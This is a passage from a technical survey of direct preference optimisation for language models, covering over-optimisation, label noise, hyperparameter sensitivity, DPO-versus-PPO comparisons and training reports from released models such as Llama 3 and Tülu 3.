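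A drop in the likelihood of preferred answers matters more when those answers are better than what the model would write. Yuan and colleagues give the examples of human-written solutions to mathematics and coding problems, and answers from a stronger model that a smaller one is meant to imitate. Refusals are another case, since almost any alternative to a refusal may be harmful. By contrast, when both answers are ordinary samples from a model still in training, it is unclear whether the preferred one should become more likely.

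The log-probability of preferred answers is therefore a useful warning but a poor measure of quality. In the Llama-3-8B runs, "Yes" lost nearly all its probability to harmless variants, while "Sure" lost less, but some of that went to "No". Developers can tell these cases apart only by sampling and reading the trained model's answers.

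## Experiments on overtraining, noisy labels and tuning

When experiments measure the quality of a model's answers throughout training, rather than at one point, quality under DPO often peaks early. How far it then declines depends on model size, label accuracy and the choice of beta.

### An early peak, then a decline

Measurements of over-optimisation began with reward models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, had a fixed "gold" reward model play the part of the human raters. They fitted a second reward model to its labels, optimised policies against that second model, and tracked the gold score. With reinforcement learning, the gain in gold score followed the formula

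$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

where a and b are fitted constants. The gain rises to a peak and then shrinks, and it is back to zero when the KL divergence reaches 7.4 times its value at the peak.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that DPO shows a pattern similar to reward model overoptimization, although it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons of summaries, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven values of beta. GPT-4 Turbo compared each model's summaries for 256 held-out prompts with those in the data set.

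For all three methods, the win rate first rose with the KL divergence and then fell. With a weak penalty, most runs peaked within the first quarter of a single pass over the data, then got worse while the KL divergence kept growing. A quarter of a pass was about 180 updates, and the learning rate was still warming up for the first 150. The smallest model drifted furthest and declined almost at once. The largest declined less, and hardly at all with IPO.

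With 256 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so the evidence comes from the pattern across dozens of runs rather than any one checkpoint. DPO and SLiC also showed this pattern with a Gemma-2 model on dialogue data. The formula fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in the square root of the KL divergence fitted about as well as the formula. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that win rates peak and then decline than that they follow this particular curve.

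At the same beta, IPO stayed closer to the reference policy than DPO did. But with the loss as Rafailov and colleagues write it, IPO is about twice as conservative as DPO at equal beta, by the measure of Tang and colleagues. IPO's milder decline may therefore come partly from a stronger effective penalty.

Padding explains only part of the problem. When Rafailov and colleagues penalized length, quality still peaked and then fell. They attribute this to the loss, which barely constrains the probabilities of unrated answers. In a toy version, they trained a small network on three demonstrations and one preference pair. All three methods moved much of the probability to sequences outside the data, and with DPO the amounts varied from run to run.

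Later work has mostly confirmed the decline and examined what makes it worse. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) cites experiments by Tang and colleagues in which both online and offline methods over-optimised, but offline methods lost more quality. The paper hypothesises that this happens because offline methods regularise the policy only on stored answers. It uses importance sampling to reweight those answers towards what the current policy would write.

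### Why training metrics miss the decline

A developer would like to stop training at the peak but cannot identify it from the usual training metrics. Rafailov and colleagues found almost no relation between a model's win rate and either its loss or the share of pairs that its implicit reward ranked correctly. With IPO, win rate was weakly related to ranking accuracy, but only because larger models did better on both.

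*The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (Mahadik, 2026) supports this with newer runs on models of several sizes from one family, over a finer grid of settings. The settings with the lowest validation loss corresponded only weakly to those with the best benchmark scores. Intermediate checkpoints provided guidance for little extra compute, which fits the finding that runs can peak long before they end.

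A model can rank answers accurately and still be unable to write a correct one. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a 1-billion-parameter model to prefer valid Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a graph once and return to the start. On new graphs, its implicit reward was higher for the valid route 99.3% of the time, but the model could not write any valid routes, even for the graphs in its training data.

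### How the implicit reward generalises

The same researchers asked why implicit rewards often rank unfamiliar answers less accurately than explicit reward models do. Both can start from the same language model and use the same preference pairs and loss. An explicit reward model adds a linear layer that turns the model's internal representation of the finished answer into a score, while the implicit reward is calculated from the probabilities of the answer's tokens.

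Razin and colleagues trained both kinds from six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, with three random seeds each. The table shows how often each kind ranked the better answer higher.

| Training data | Test answers | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same source | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
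| Mathematics | Same source | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Another mathematics set | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit reward did worse than a separate reward model when the wording changed but the subject stayed the same, and about as well or better when the subject changed.

The explanation is that tokens share a fixed total probability, so raising the probability of "Yes" can lower that of "Sure", which means the same thing and could appear in the same place. Training can therefore lower the implicit reward of an answer that rephrases a preferred one. An explicit reward model instead depends on the internal representation, which tends to be similar for answers with similar meanings.

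A smaller experiment isolated this effect. The researchers wrote four answers that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, and trained four models to prefer agreement. Both kinds of reward ranked the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit reward was still always right, but the implicit reward was right only 2% of the time, far worse than guessing.

These tests measure how well the policy ranks responses, not the quality of the text it generates. They matter most to developers who reuse a DPO model as a judge, for instance to label the next round of data. The results also suggest that preference pairs should express the same judgement in varied wording.

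### Flipped labels

Raters make mistakes, so researchers test methods by swapping the preferred and rejected answers in a random share ε of the pairs. If raters favour one answer in a pair 73% of the time and 40% of the labels are then flipped, the observed majority shrinks to 55% and DPO's best margin falls from 1 to 0.19. With unlimited labels, DPO would still rank the two answers correctly, but the policy would stay too close to the reference policy, as if beta were about five times as large. With one label per pair, however, every flipped label pushes the policy in the wrong direction.

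Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, correct the loss for a known flip rate. Write L(w, l) for the DPO loss on a pair as labelled and L(l, w) for the loss with the label reversed. Their method, robust DPO (rDPO), minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rDPO}}=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(w,l)-\varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(l,w)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

At a flip rate of 40%, this loss is three times the ordinary loss minus twice the reversed one. Averaged over the random flips, it equals the DPO loss on clean labels, so the best margin in the example is 1 again. An older remedy, conservative DPO (cDPO), adds the reversed loss instead of subtracting it. This lowers the best margin to 0.04, which is even smaller than with ordinary DPO on the noisy labels.

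For log-linear policies and data with good coverage, Chowdhury and colleagues prove that rDPO's shortfall in reward is of order

$$\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

for d policy parameters and n pairs. Matching the accuracy of clean data takes about 1.6 times as many labels when 10% are wrong and 25 times as many when 40% are.

rDPO's correction has a drawback that does not appear in the theorem, because the theorem limits the size of the model's parameters. On a pair with a single label, DPO's gradient weight shrinks towards zero as the margin grows, but rDPO's never falls below ε/(1−2ε), which is 2 at a flip rate of 40%. Its loss therefore has no lower bound, and training keeps increasing the margin indefinitely. At the same flip rate, cDPO stops at a margin of 0.41. rDPO thus needs early stopping the most, although it best preserves the strength of preferences.

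Chowdhury and colleagues tested the methods on film reviews. They used a sentiment classifier as the true reward and flipped 40% of the 10,000 training labels. The table shows the average reward. A policy trained with DPO on clean labels stayed at 0.99 throughout.

| Method | After 200 steps | After 400 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| cDPO | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
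| IPO | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| SLiC | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| rDPO | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Using a separate reward model did not protect PPO from the effect of flipped labels. PPO's reward fell from 0.99 with clean labels to 0.78 with flipped ones, and applying the same correction to the reward model raised it to 0.94.

On real dialogue data, where the label error rate is unknown, rDPO worked best with an assumed rate of 10%. GPT-4 judged the answers of a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model. Relative to the starting model, the win rate improved by 51% with rDPO, 46% with DPO and 39% with cDPO. The researchers chose the 10% rate by testing rDPO and then used it for cDPO too, which slightly favours rDPO, their own method.

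Random flips are also easier to handle than real mistakes, which cluster on certain kinds of answer. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) simulates both kinds of error. DPO's relative error exceeded rDPO's by 0.23 with random flips and by 0.11 when the chance of a flip depended on features of the answers. cDPO did worse than plain DPO in both cases. The paper's method, which estimates how reliable each comparison is and can reverse a label that looks wrong, improved on rDPO by 0.03. However, every method was tuned on clean validation data, which a developer with noisy labels may not have.

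Errors can also enter before preference training begins. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) mixed the output of an untuned GPT-2 model into the supervised training data for a film-review task and left the preference pairs unchanged. At the same KL divergence, DPO then earned less reward than it did with clean supervised data. The difference disappeared once the divergence passed about 10, so the policy could make up for the bad start only by moving far from its reference.

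### Noise across repeated rounds

Errors can accumulate over repeated rounds of training, because each new reference policy keeps what the previous round learned, right or wrong. Fu and Xue (2026) measured this in *TPMM-DPO* with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The first of three rounds used existing human comparisons. In each later round, the latest model wrote new answers and served as the reference, and a 13-billion-parameter reward model labelled the answers. Fu and Xue flipped a share of the labels in every round. The table shows win rates against the supervised starting model, as judged by GPT-4.1-nano.

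| Labels flipped | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 3 with merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% | 70.8% |
| 10% | 56.8% | 61.5% | 59.7% | 68.4% |
| 30% | 53.0% | 55.4% | 53.2% | 58.9% |
| 50% | 50.6% | 50.1% | 49.0% | 50.1% |
| 70% | 49.2% | 46.7% | 42.8% | 46.4% |

With no added noise, iterative DPO improved in every round. With 10% of labels flipped, it peaked in the second round and then declined. The decline was larger on prompts from a different data set, from 57.4% to 51.1%, which is almost level with the starting model. The theory of repeated rounds predicts that refreshing the reference each round compounds the reward even with perfect labels, but three rounds were too few to show harm from that alone.

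As a remedy, Fu and Xue use a weighted average of the parameters of all the models so far as the reference, instead of the latest model. They freeze those models and learn only the averaging coefficients, choosing them so that the merged model favours the preferred answers. An entropy bonus keeps the coefficients spread out. Without it, nearly all the weight went to one model and the third-round win rate was 63.0%, compared with 68.4% at the best setting and 63.7% with a plain average.

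Merging raised the third-round win rate by 6.9 points even when no labels were flipped, so protection from noise cannot fully explain the gain. The bottom row of the table does not test robustness, because when 70% of labels are wrong, most of them favour the worse answer, and a method that fits them well should perform worse. At 10% noise, rDPO reached 65.9% without merging, so correcting the loss achieved much of the same improvement.

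### Beta, learning rate and number of passes

Studies disagree about how sensitive DPO is to its settings. Yan and colleagues say it is most sensitive to beta, ahead of the learning rate. In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026), changing either one made little difference. The task in that study was to classify whether two sentences were paraphrases, and every preference pair consisted of the correct label and the incorrect one, so the data contained little ambiguity.

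Beta can matter a lot when preference pairs are unreliable. *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026) describes a model that chose its own preferred and rejected answers. At the usual beta of 0.1, the trained model solved 5.06% of problems on the first attempt. The best configuration used a beta of 5 and solved 13.56%, still worse than supervised training. With a larger beta, the policy can fit misleading pairs while changing less.

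*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) reports a sweep over all three settings for an 8-billion-parameter model that judges legal answers:

- **Beta:** Accuracy was 70.1% at 0.01 and 71.8% at 0.05, and it was highest at 0.1.
- **Learning rate:** At 5 × 10⁻⁶ the model learned too slowly and reached 70.5%. At ten times that rate, gradients spiked on pairs involving refusals.
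- **Passes over the data:** One pass gave 69.8%. Three passes worked best, and a fourth lowered accuracy on held-out data by half a point.

Each configuration had only one random seed. A later version of the model varied by 0.6 points across three seeds, so the loss from the fourth pass could be chance. The summarisation runs peaked earlier, within a quarter of a pass, but this may not contradict the sweep, because this model's task is to judge answers, and ranking accuracy can stay high long after the quality of a policy's own writing has begun to fall.

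Some published sweeps do not show a clear difference between the values they compare. *Aligning Language Models with Clinical Expertise* (2025) recommends a beta of 0.05 for nursing notes. Perplexity was 14.20, 13.98 and 14.12 for betas of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, with standard deviations of about 2.9. Only a beta of 0.05 beat supervised training by a statistically significant amount, but the tests did not compare the three betas with one another.

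Mahadik's grid helps explain the conflicting advice. The best learning rate changed with model size, and settings tuned on one training set did not carry over to another. A developer who copies beta and the learning rate from a paper is therefore assuming that the two data sets are similar, which may not be true.

Another option is to choose a loss that depends less on tuning. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* (Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues, 2024) compared how preference methods respond to changes in their settings when the test data differ from the training data. In its experiments, a version of DPO that divides log-probabilities by answer length was more stable across settings and also produced shorter answers.

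### Sharpness-aware training

Changing the optimiser can also make DPO less fragile. Sharpness-aware minimisation looks for weights around which the loss stays low in every direction. Before each update, it moves the weights a short distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest. It computes the gradient there and applies it to the original weights. This takes a second forward and backward pass, which nearly doubles the compute needed for training.

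*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* introduces a cheaper version for DPO that shifts only the last layer, which holds 4.6% of the weights in Pythia-2.8B. Training then takes only 2–3% longer. The supporting theory treats the model's internal features as fixed and splits the prediction error into directions of different curvature λ. One step changes the error e in each direction to approximately

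$$\big(1-\eta\mu\,(\lambda+\tilde\rho\,\lambda^2)\big)\,e$$

where η is the step size, μ the squared length of the feature vector and ρ̃ a rescaled ρ. Pushing down a rejected answer corresponds to a negative η, so the error grows, and it grows fastest where the curvature is high. A ρ̃ of the same sign as η slows this growth. With ημ at −0.1 and ρ̃ at −1, the error in a direction of curvature 0.5 grows by 2.5% per step instead of 5%, while a direction of curvature 0.05 is almost unaffected.

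The researchers tested the change on Pythia-2.8B, with GPT-5-mini as judge, and on Mistral-7B:

| Test | DPO | With sharpness-aware training |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, against the starting model | 70.5% | 72.3% |
| Dialogue, against preferred answers in the data | 56.4% | 60.5% |
| Summaries, against the starting model | 84.2% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, against preferred answers in the data | 34.8% | 36.6% |
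| Mistral-7B on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts | 19.0% | 23.1% |

SLiC and another DPO variant also improved. But the method adds its own setting, ρ, which was 0.0001 for the Pythia figures above. When ρ was 0.001, the win rate of summaries against the data set's preferred summaries fell to 29.9%, and when it was 0.00001, two of the four Pythia results were worse than with plain DPO.

The researchers also repeated the experiment in which refusal training made Gemma-2B-IT refuse less. DPO lowered the refusal rate on training prompts from 80.5% to 77.0%, a much smaller drop than in the original experiment, where the rate fell to 54.8%. Sharpness-aware training raised it to 81.4%, filtering by CHES score raised it to 84.6%, and the two together raised it to 93.2%. On held-out prompts, the rate was 70.8% with DPO and 75.4% with sharpness-aware training. All the held-out figures are consistent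 with a test set of only 65 prompts, which would make that difference three refusals.

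## Head-to-head comparisons of methods and how they are scored

Head-to-head comparisons run several methods on the same task to find which produces the best model, whereas training experiments follow one method as its settings change. Which method comes out ahead often depends on how the researchers scored the models and how carefully they tuned each method.

### What each measure leaves out

A win rate is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the model's answer to a rival's. Preference training is meant to produce answers people prefer, so human judges come closest to measuring its success, but they are expensive and their verdicts depend on who is judging. Language models are cheaper judges, but they tend to favour long answers. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* also cites several studies in which many of these models failed to notice when answers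 broke the user's instructions.

AlpacaEval 2, a popular set of general prompts, also reports a length-controlled win rate to reduce the effect of the judge's preference for longer answers. It fits a statistical model of the judge's choices, with the difference in length as one input, and estimates how often the language model being tested would win if both answers were equally long. This adjustment can't distinguish padding from useful detail, and it doesn't correct for other features the judge may like, such as headings or a confident tone.

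Ranking accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which the model gives the preferred answer the higher probability, needs no judge. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* reports accuracies of only 40–42% for four released models on a public validation set, or 53–54% after dividing log-probabilities by length. The raw figures are low partly because preferred answers tend to be longer. With perfect optimisation, raw accuracy would have been at least 93% at a mid-range beta. That estimate is probably too high, because the calculation treats a unanimous vote by a few raters as a near-certain preference.

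The same researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with DPO on dialogue data. At its lowest validation loss, the model correctly ranked fewer than 10% of the training pairs that the reference policy had ranked wrongly. Win rate and ranking accuracy both rose early in training, but then the win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising. A model can rank pairs badly and still write good answers, because it rarely writes either answer in the pair. Many papers instead report reward accuracy, the share of pairs with a positive margin, which is a more lenient test.

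Task benchmarks, such as mathematics problems, use an answer key instead of a judge, but they are a poor measure of whether people find the answers helpful. Their scores can also move in the opposite direction to win rates. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024), AlpacaEval scores kept rising as training against a reward model continued, but scores fell on school mathematics and on IFEval, which checks compliance with precise instructions.

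A win rate does not show whether training has converged on the intended policy, because a policy further from the optimum can win more often. Suppose the reference policy gives two answers equal probability, beta is 1, and raters prefer the better answer 73% of the time. The intended policy, the RLHF optimum, then gives the better answer 73% of the time and wins 55% of comparisons with the reference policy, counting identical answers as half a win. A collapsed policy that always gives the better answer wins 62%.

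### DPO against PPO

In early 2024, DPO models led many academic benchmarks, while the best-known commercial chatbots had used PPO. To investigate this discrepancy, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) compared the two methods on dialogue, safety and programming tasks in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*. In the dialogue comparison, which used a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, GPT-4 rated PPO's answer better in 42% of cases and DPO's in 30%, with the rest ties. PPO's lead narrowed to 36% against 28% when DPO was applied iteratively with labels from a reward model.

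The safety experiments separate the effect of the data from the effect of the algorithm. Each answer in the data set has a label of safe or unsafe, and the aim was to train a model that puts safety before helpfulness.

| Training | Share of safe answers |
|---|---|
| DPO after general supervised fine-tuning | 55.4% |
| DPO after further fine-tuning on safe answers | 71.8% |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe answers | 80.8% |
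| The same, also without pairs of two safe answers | 95.8% |
| Iterative DPO, four rounds | 99.9% |
| PPO after general supervised fine-tuning | 99.5% |

With better data, iterative DPO matched PPO on safety without any change to DPO's loss, but its answers were less helpful. On a learned helpfulness score, PPO's answers were 1.69 points above those of an existing safety-trained model, and iterative DPO's were 2.96 points below.

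PPO's largest advantage came in programming, where test cases supplied the reward and neither method needed a learned reward model. On introductory problems from the APPS benchmark, a 34-billion-parameter model solved 38.6% within five attempts after supervised fine-tuning, 34.2% after iterative DPO and 44.4% after PPO. On the harder CodeContests problems, PPO raised the success rate from 15.2% to 22.4%, while offline DPO lowered it to zero and the model wrote meaningless fragments of code. But with a 7-billion-parameter model, PPO did no better than supervised fine-tuning on APPS.

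These PPO results, including the lead over iterative DPO, depended on careful tuning. The first version solved only 18.0% of the introductory problems, far below iterative DPO. Normalising the advantage, an estimate of how much better an answer scored than expected, raised this to 38.1%. Larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and letting the reference policy slowly follow the current policy raised it to 44.4%. Together these changes added 26 points, while the final PPO model led iterative DPO by 10 points.

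Ivison and colleagues measured how much the data, algorithm and reward model each contribute to performance. They trained Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model, and averaged its scores on 11 benchmarks covering six categories of skill.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 56.8 |
| DPO on the worst preference data | 51.5 |
| DPO on the best preference data | 61.0 |
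| PPO on the best preference data | 62.2 |
| The same, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model instead of 13 billion | 62.8 |
| The same, with extra mathematics and coding prompts | 62.4 |

The choice of data changed the score by 9.5 points. Switching from DPO to PPO added 1.2 points on the best data and 0.7 on average over five data sets. The larger reward model added 0.6 points overall, but it raised the score on school mathematics from 53% to 58%.

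The gap between PPO and DPO averages 0.7 points but varies widely by skill. PPO did better at coding on all five data sets, by an average of 2.9 points, while DPO scored higher for truthfulness on four of them. PPO's average lead of 2.3 points in safety comes almost entirely from one data set of volunteers' votes, on which DPO's score dropped to 67.3 and PPO's to 79.4. On the other four, the two methods were within a point of each other. PPO led by 3.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, so a paper that reported only that benchmark would have shown a gap about five times as large as the average.

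In a repeat with Llama 3 8B, DPO scored 64.1 and PPO scored 64.9, or 65.8 with the largest reward model. But PPO could still fail despite its better average. When the researchers added the extra prompts, its score fell to 58.9, below the supervised model's 61.3.

### What fresh answers add

PPO learns from its own answers, so part of its advantage may come from fresh data instead of the reinforcement learning algorithm. According to Ivison and colleagues' summary, Tajwar and colleagues (2024) found that on-policy sampling matters when the best answers are far from what the starting model usually writes and the preference data are skewed. Tajwar and colleagues also stressed the value of making bad answers less likely. Fresh answers helped in other experiments with DPO too. In Xu and colleagues' safety task, the first round of iterative DPO produced 86.7% safe answers, compared with 71.8% for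 offline DPO from the same supervised model.

Fresh answers take a lot of compute, because the model must write several for each prompt and a judge must score them all. DOTA, introduced by Zhang, Wang and colleagues in *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs* (2026), chooses prompts before generating most of the answers. It looks for pairs that would produce a large gradient, a sign that the model has not yet learned the preference. On Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, this cut compute to a third with no loss of quality across 13 tasks. Kim and colleagues also warn that repeated training on one AI annotator's labels can lead to overfitting or degenerate behaviour.

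It is less obvious why fresh answers help when their labels come from a reward model. If developers fitted that model to the same human comparisons that DPO uses, the new labels contain no new human judgement. By the data processing inequality, passing data through a model can lose information about the raters but can't add any. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove that, under idealised assumptions such as exact optimisation, training through a reward model gives the same result as training the policy directly if the reward model and the policy can express the same rewards.

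They then tested this on summarisation with Pythia models. Both arms used DPO's loss and the same settings, including the number of gradient steps, so only the training pairs differed. In the online arm, a reward model fitted to the original comparisons scored 25 new summaries per prompt, and the best and worst became a preference pair. Across three seeds, GPT-4o preferred the online models' summaries. A round of online training also improved a model already trained with offline DPO, without any new human labels.

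Several explanations fit this result poorly. Better control of the KL divergence can't fully explain it, because both arms used the same penalty. Nearly tripling the number of training examples hardly changed the win rate, which is evidence against the idea that extra samples simply made optimisation easier. Online training still improved the offline policy when all the comparisons came from one model, which makes it less likely that the result arose because reward models make better use of varied data.

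Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that judging a response is easier than writing one. It is easier, for example, to check that a route through a maze reaches the exit without crossing a wall than to know which way to turn at every junction. Similarly, a reward model can learn a fairly simple scoring rule from limited data, and training then searches only among policies that do well by some simple rule, whereas offline DPO has to search among all policies.

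Their experiments support this explanation in two ways. Reward models predicted held-out preferences better than policies trained on the same pairs. A reward model much smaller than the policy also picked the best of several summaries almost as well as one the same size as the policy, which suggests that the scoring rule is simple. The explanation also fits the theory of Shi and colleagues, in which a policy must learn a more complicated function. But the evidence comes from one task, and the researchers accept that the rejected explanations may still contribute. The scoring rule may be harder to learn in mathematics, where a larger reward model improved results by five points.

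The information argument doesn't apply when the fresh answers get independent labels, because new human judgements or the results of running a program give the model information it could not have learned from the old comparisons.

### Direct methods under equal tuning

Papers that introduce a new direct method usually show it beating DPO. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) tested such claims in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* by tuning eight methods over the same grid of at least six betas and four learning rates. They added a separate supervised stage and a beta parameter to ORPO and a similar method, ASFT, so the versions they tested were not quite the published ones.

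In summarisation with a 3-billion-parameter model, seven of the eight methods had win rates between 90.2% and 92.6%. With 500 summaries per method, the standard error is about 1.3 points, so the order among those seven means little. ASFT scored 87.2%. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on general chat data showed clearer differences on Arena-Hard:

| Method | Type of loss | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
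| SimPO | pairwise | 21.5% |
| ORPO | pairwise | 20.9% |
| IPO | pairwise | 19.1% |
| DPO | pairwise | 19.0% |
| APO-Zero | pointwise | 17.3% |
| Cal-DPO | pointwise | 15.2% |
| NCA | pointwise | 15.1% |
| ASFT | pointwise | 13.5% |

A pairwise loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' scores, while a pointwise loss separately pushes the preferred answer's score up and the rejected answer's score down. Each figure has a margin of error of 1.5 to 2 points, so methods with neighbouring ranks are hard to tell apart, but all four pairwise methods beat all four pointwise ones. If the ranking were random, the chance of this would be 1 in 70 (p = 0.014). The same split appeared with Mistral 7B but wasn't clear with the 3-billion-parameter model.

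Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses waste some of the model's capacity on raising or lowering all the scores for a prompt together, which doesn't change the ranking. On easy tasks the model has capacity to spare, and on very hard ones neither type of loss performs well. This would explain why the two types differed mainly at intermediate difficulty, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the pattern.

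Tuning often mattered more than the choice of method. On summaries, adding and tuning beta raised ORPO's win rate by 7.0 points and ASFT's by 43.4. Using 5–10% of the supervised data was enough to reach at least 95% of the final score. The study's main limits are that its general-chat results rest on one preference data set and that all its models date from 2023 or 2024.

### How a comparison can create a winner

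Papers from 2026 that use newer training recipes don't always tune methods so evenly. *GAW-PO* (2026) bases its comparison on the recipe for Olmo 3 7B, an open model from late 2025, and uses the same learning rate for most methods. The model didn't learn with SimPO at the learning rate recommended in SimPO's code, so the researchers doubled it. KTO needed half the shared rate. For IPO they reused DPO's beta, although the same beta restrains the model to different degrees under the two losses. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) lists a single setting per method, with a learning rate ten times as high for ORPO as for DPO. It also limits training texts to 1,024 tokens for SimPO and 512 for DPO.

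The choice of checkpoint can matter even more. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) compares several methods on a reading-comprehension test, using a shared learning rate and a single random seed. At their best checkpoints, IPO scored 55.7 and DPO 56.0. By the end of training, IPO had dropped to 46.0 and DPO only to 54.6. IPO therefore looks unstable in the final scores but about equal to DPO in the best ones.

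Part of IPO's decline may come from its software implementation. IPO's target for the gap between the two log ratios is 1/(2β), which is 5 when beta is 0.1. If the log ratios are sums over 100-token answers, an average difference of 0.05 per token is enough. The software in this comparison divides by length first, so the same beta requires a far larger change to the policy, with an average difference of 5 per token.

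Extra tuning can make a method look better even when the settings make no real difference. Suppose two methods are equally good, and each measured score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, about the same as for raw win rates on AlpacaEval 2. If a team reports the best of 24 runs for its own method and a single run for the rival, its method will lead by 2.3 points on average, which is at least as large as many published improvements.

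Controlling for answer length can reverse a ranking. In one comparison by Gorbatovski and colleagues, DPO led ORPO on raw win rate by 20.0% to 17.8%, but ORPO led on length-controlled win rate by 24.1% to 23.4%. Length control raised ORPO's win rate more, which suggests that its answers were shorter. Neither lead is large compared with the margin of error, although a table that bolds the highest score would mark either one as a win.

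Bias from a shared judge is harder to detect. GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback, the preference data set behind many of these comparisons, and GPT-4 models also judge AlpacaEval 2. A method that fits GPT-4's preferences more closely, including its mistakes, will score higher. Ivison and colleagues found UltraFeedback to be the best of their data sets, 2.9 points ahead of the best human-labelled one. The lead is still 2.1 points without the instruction-following category, which contains the AlpacaEval tests, so shared preferences explain only part of it. Readers can't make this check when a study reports only a win rate.

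### Findings that recur across studies

Carefully tuned PPO matches or beats DPO in both large comparisons, with the most consistent advantage in coding. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, reaches a similar view from the same literature. The size of the advantage is much less certain, because PPO leads by less than one point on a broad average, while DPO fails completely on competitive programming.

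The importance of data is another recurring finding. Lambert tells students that the algorithm matters far less than the base model and the data, and that DPO produces a solid model but not the best one. Lambert co-authored *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, so this is not independent confirmation. Xu and colleagues' safety experiments provide that confirmation, since changes to the data raised DPO's score by 40 points before any on-policy training.

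Training on newly generated answers improved DPO in dialogue, safety and summarisation, but in programming it did not improve DPO enough to match supervised fine-tuning. On CodeContests, iterative DPO scored 3.2%, compared with zero for offline DPO and 15.2% for supervised fine-tuning. On APPS, iterative DPO did worse than supervised fine-tuning at all three model sizes, even though running the programs gave nearly perfect labels.

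## What developers report from training released models

Controlled comparisons mostly use small models and a single training stage. Technical reports on released models cover whole training pipelines and describe problems that rarely appear in small experiments. But their evidence is observational, because developers describe the recipe they released, seldom train the same model without its preference stage, and change many things between models.

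### Llama 3: keeping special tokens out of the loss

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta trained a model with 405 billion parameters in six rounds, each consisting of supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. In each round, annotators compared answers from two different models and rated the strength of their preference on four levels. Meta kept only pairs from the top two levels and ran DPO mainly on the newest batches, so that the answers resembled what the current policy would write. It set beta to 0.1 and the learning rate to 10⁻⁵.

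The pipeline still contained a reward model. The developers trained it on all the preference data and used it to pick the best of 10 to 30 sampled answers for the supervised stage.

During DPO, models sometimes repeated text at the end of an answer or stopped abruptly. The developers suspected the special tokens that mark where a message begins and ends. These tokens occur in both answers of a pair, so the loss pushes the same token's probability both up and down. The analysis of gradient entanglement supports this explanation for the end marker, whose two updates do not cancel because it follows different text in each answer. Leaving the special tokens out of the loss made training more stable.

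The developers also added a likelihood term on the preferred answers, with a coefficient of 0.2, to keep those answers from becoming less likely. They averaged the weights of models from several runs. They tried PPO and found that DPO needed less compute and performed better, especially at following instructions, but they gave no figures.

The developers of Ling, a 300-billion-parameter model, used the opposite mask. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) explains that they ran an extra DPO phase to correct formatting and applied the loss only to the formatting, so that training would not penalise sound reasoning in the rejected answers. Both teams were working around the same property of DPO, which lowers the probability of a whole rejected answer, including the parts that are fine.

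### Tülu 3 and dividing by length

Tülu 3, an open recipe that the Allen Institute for AI published in November 2024, added a third stage after supervised fine-tuning and DPO. This stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer, for instance against a known solution. The preference labels for DPO came from AI models. Lambert, who co-led the project, says that including some answers from the model being trained helps DPO act on the tokens that this model would produce.

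Tülu 3 used length-normalised DPO, which divides each log ratio by the number of tokens in the answer. The margin becomes

$$m = \frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}$$

The division by length is the same as in SimPO, but the loss keeps the reference policy. Because of the division, a beta of 25 has the same effect as a beta of 0.1 in ordinary DPO on a 250-token answer, and 0.025 on a 1,000-token answer.

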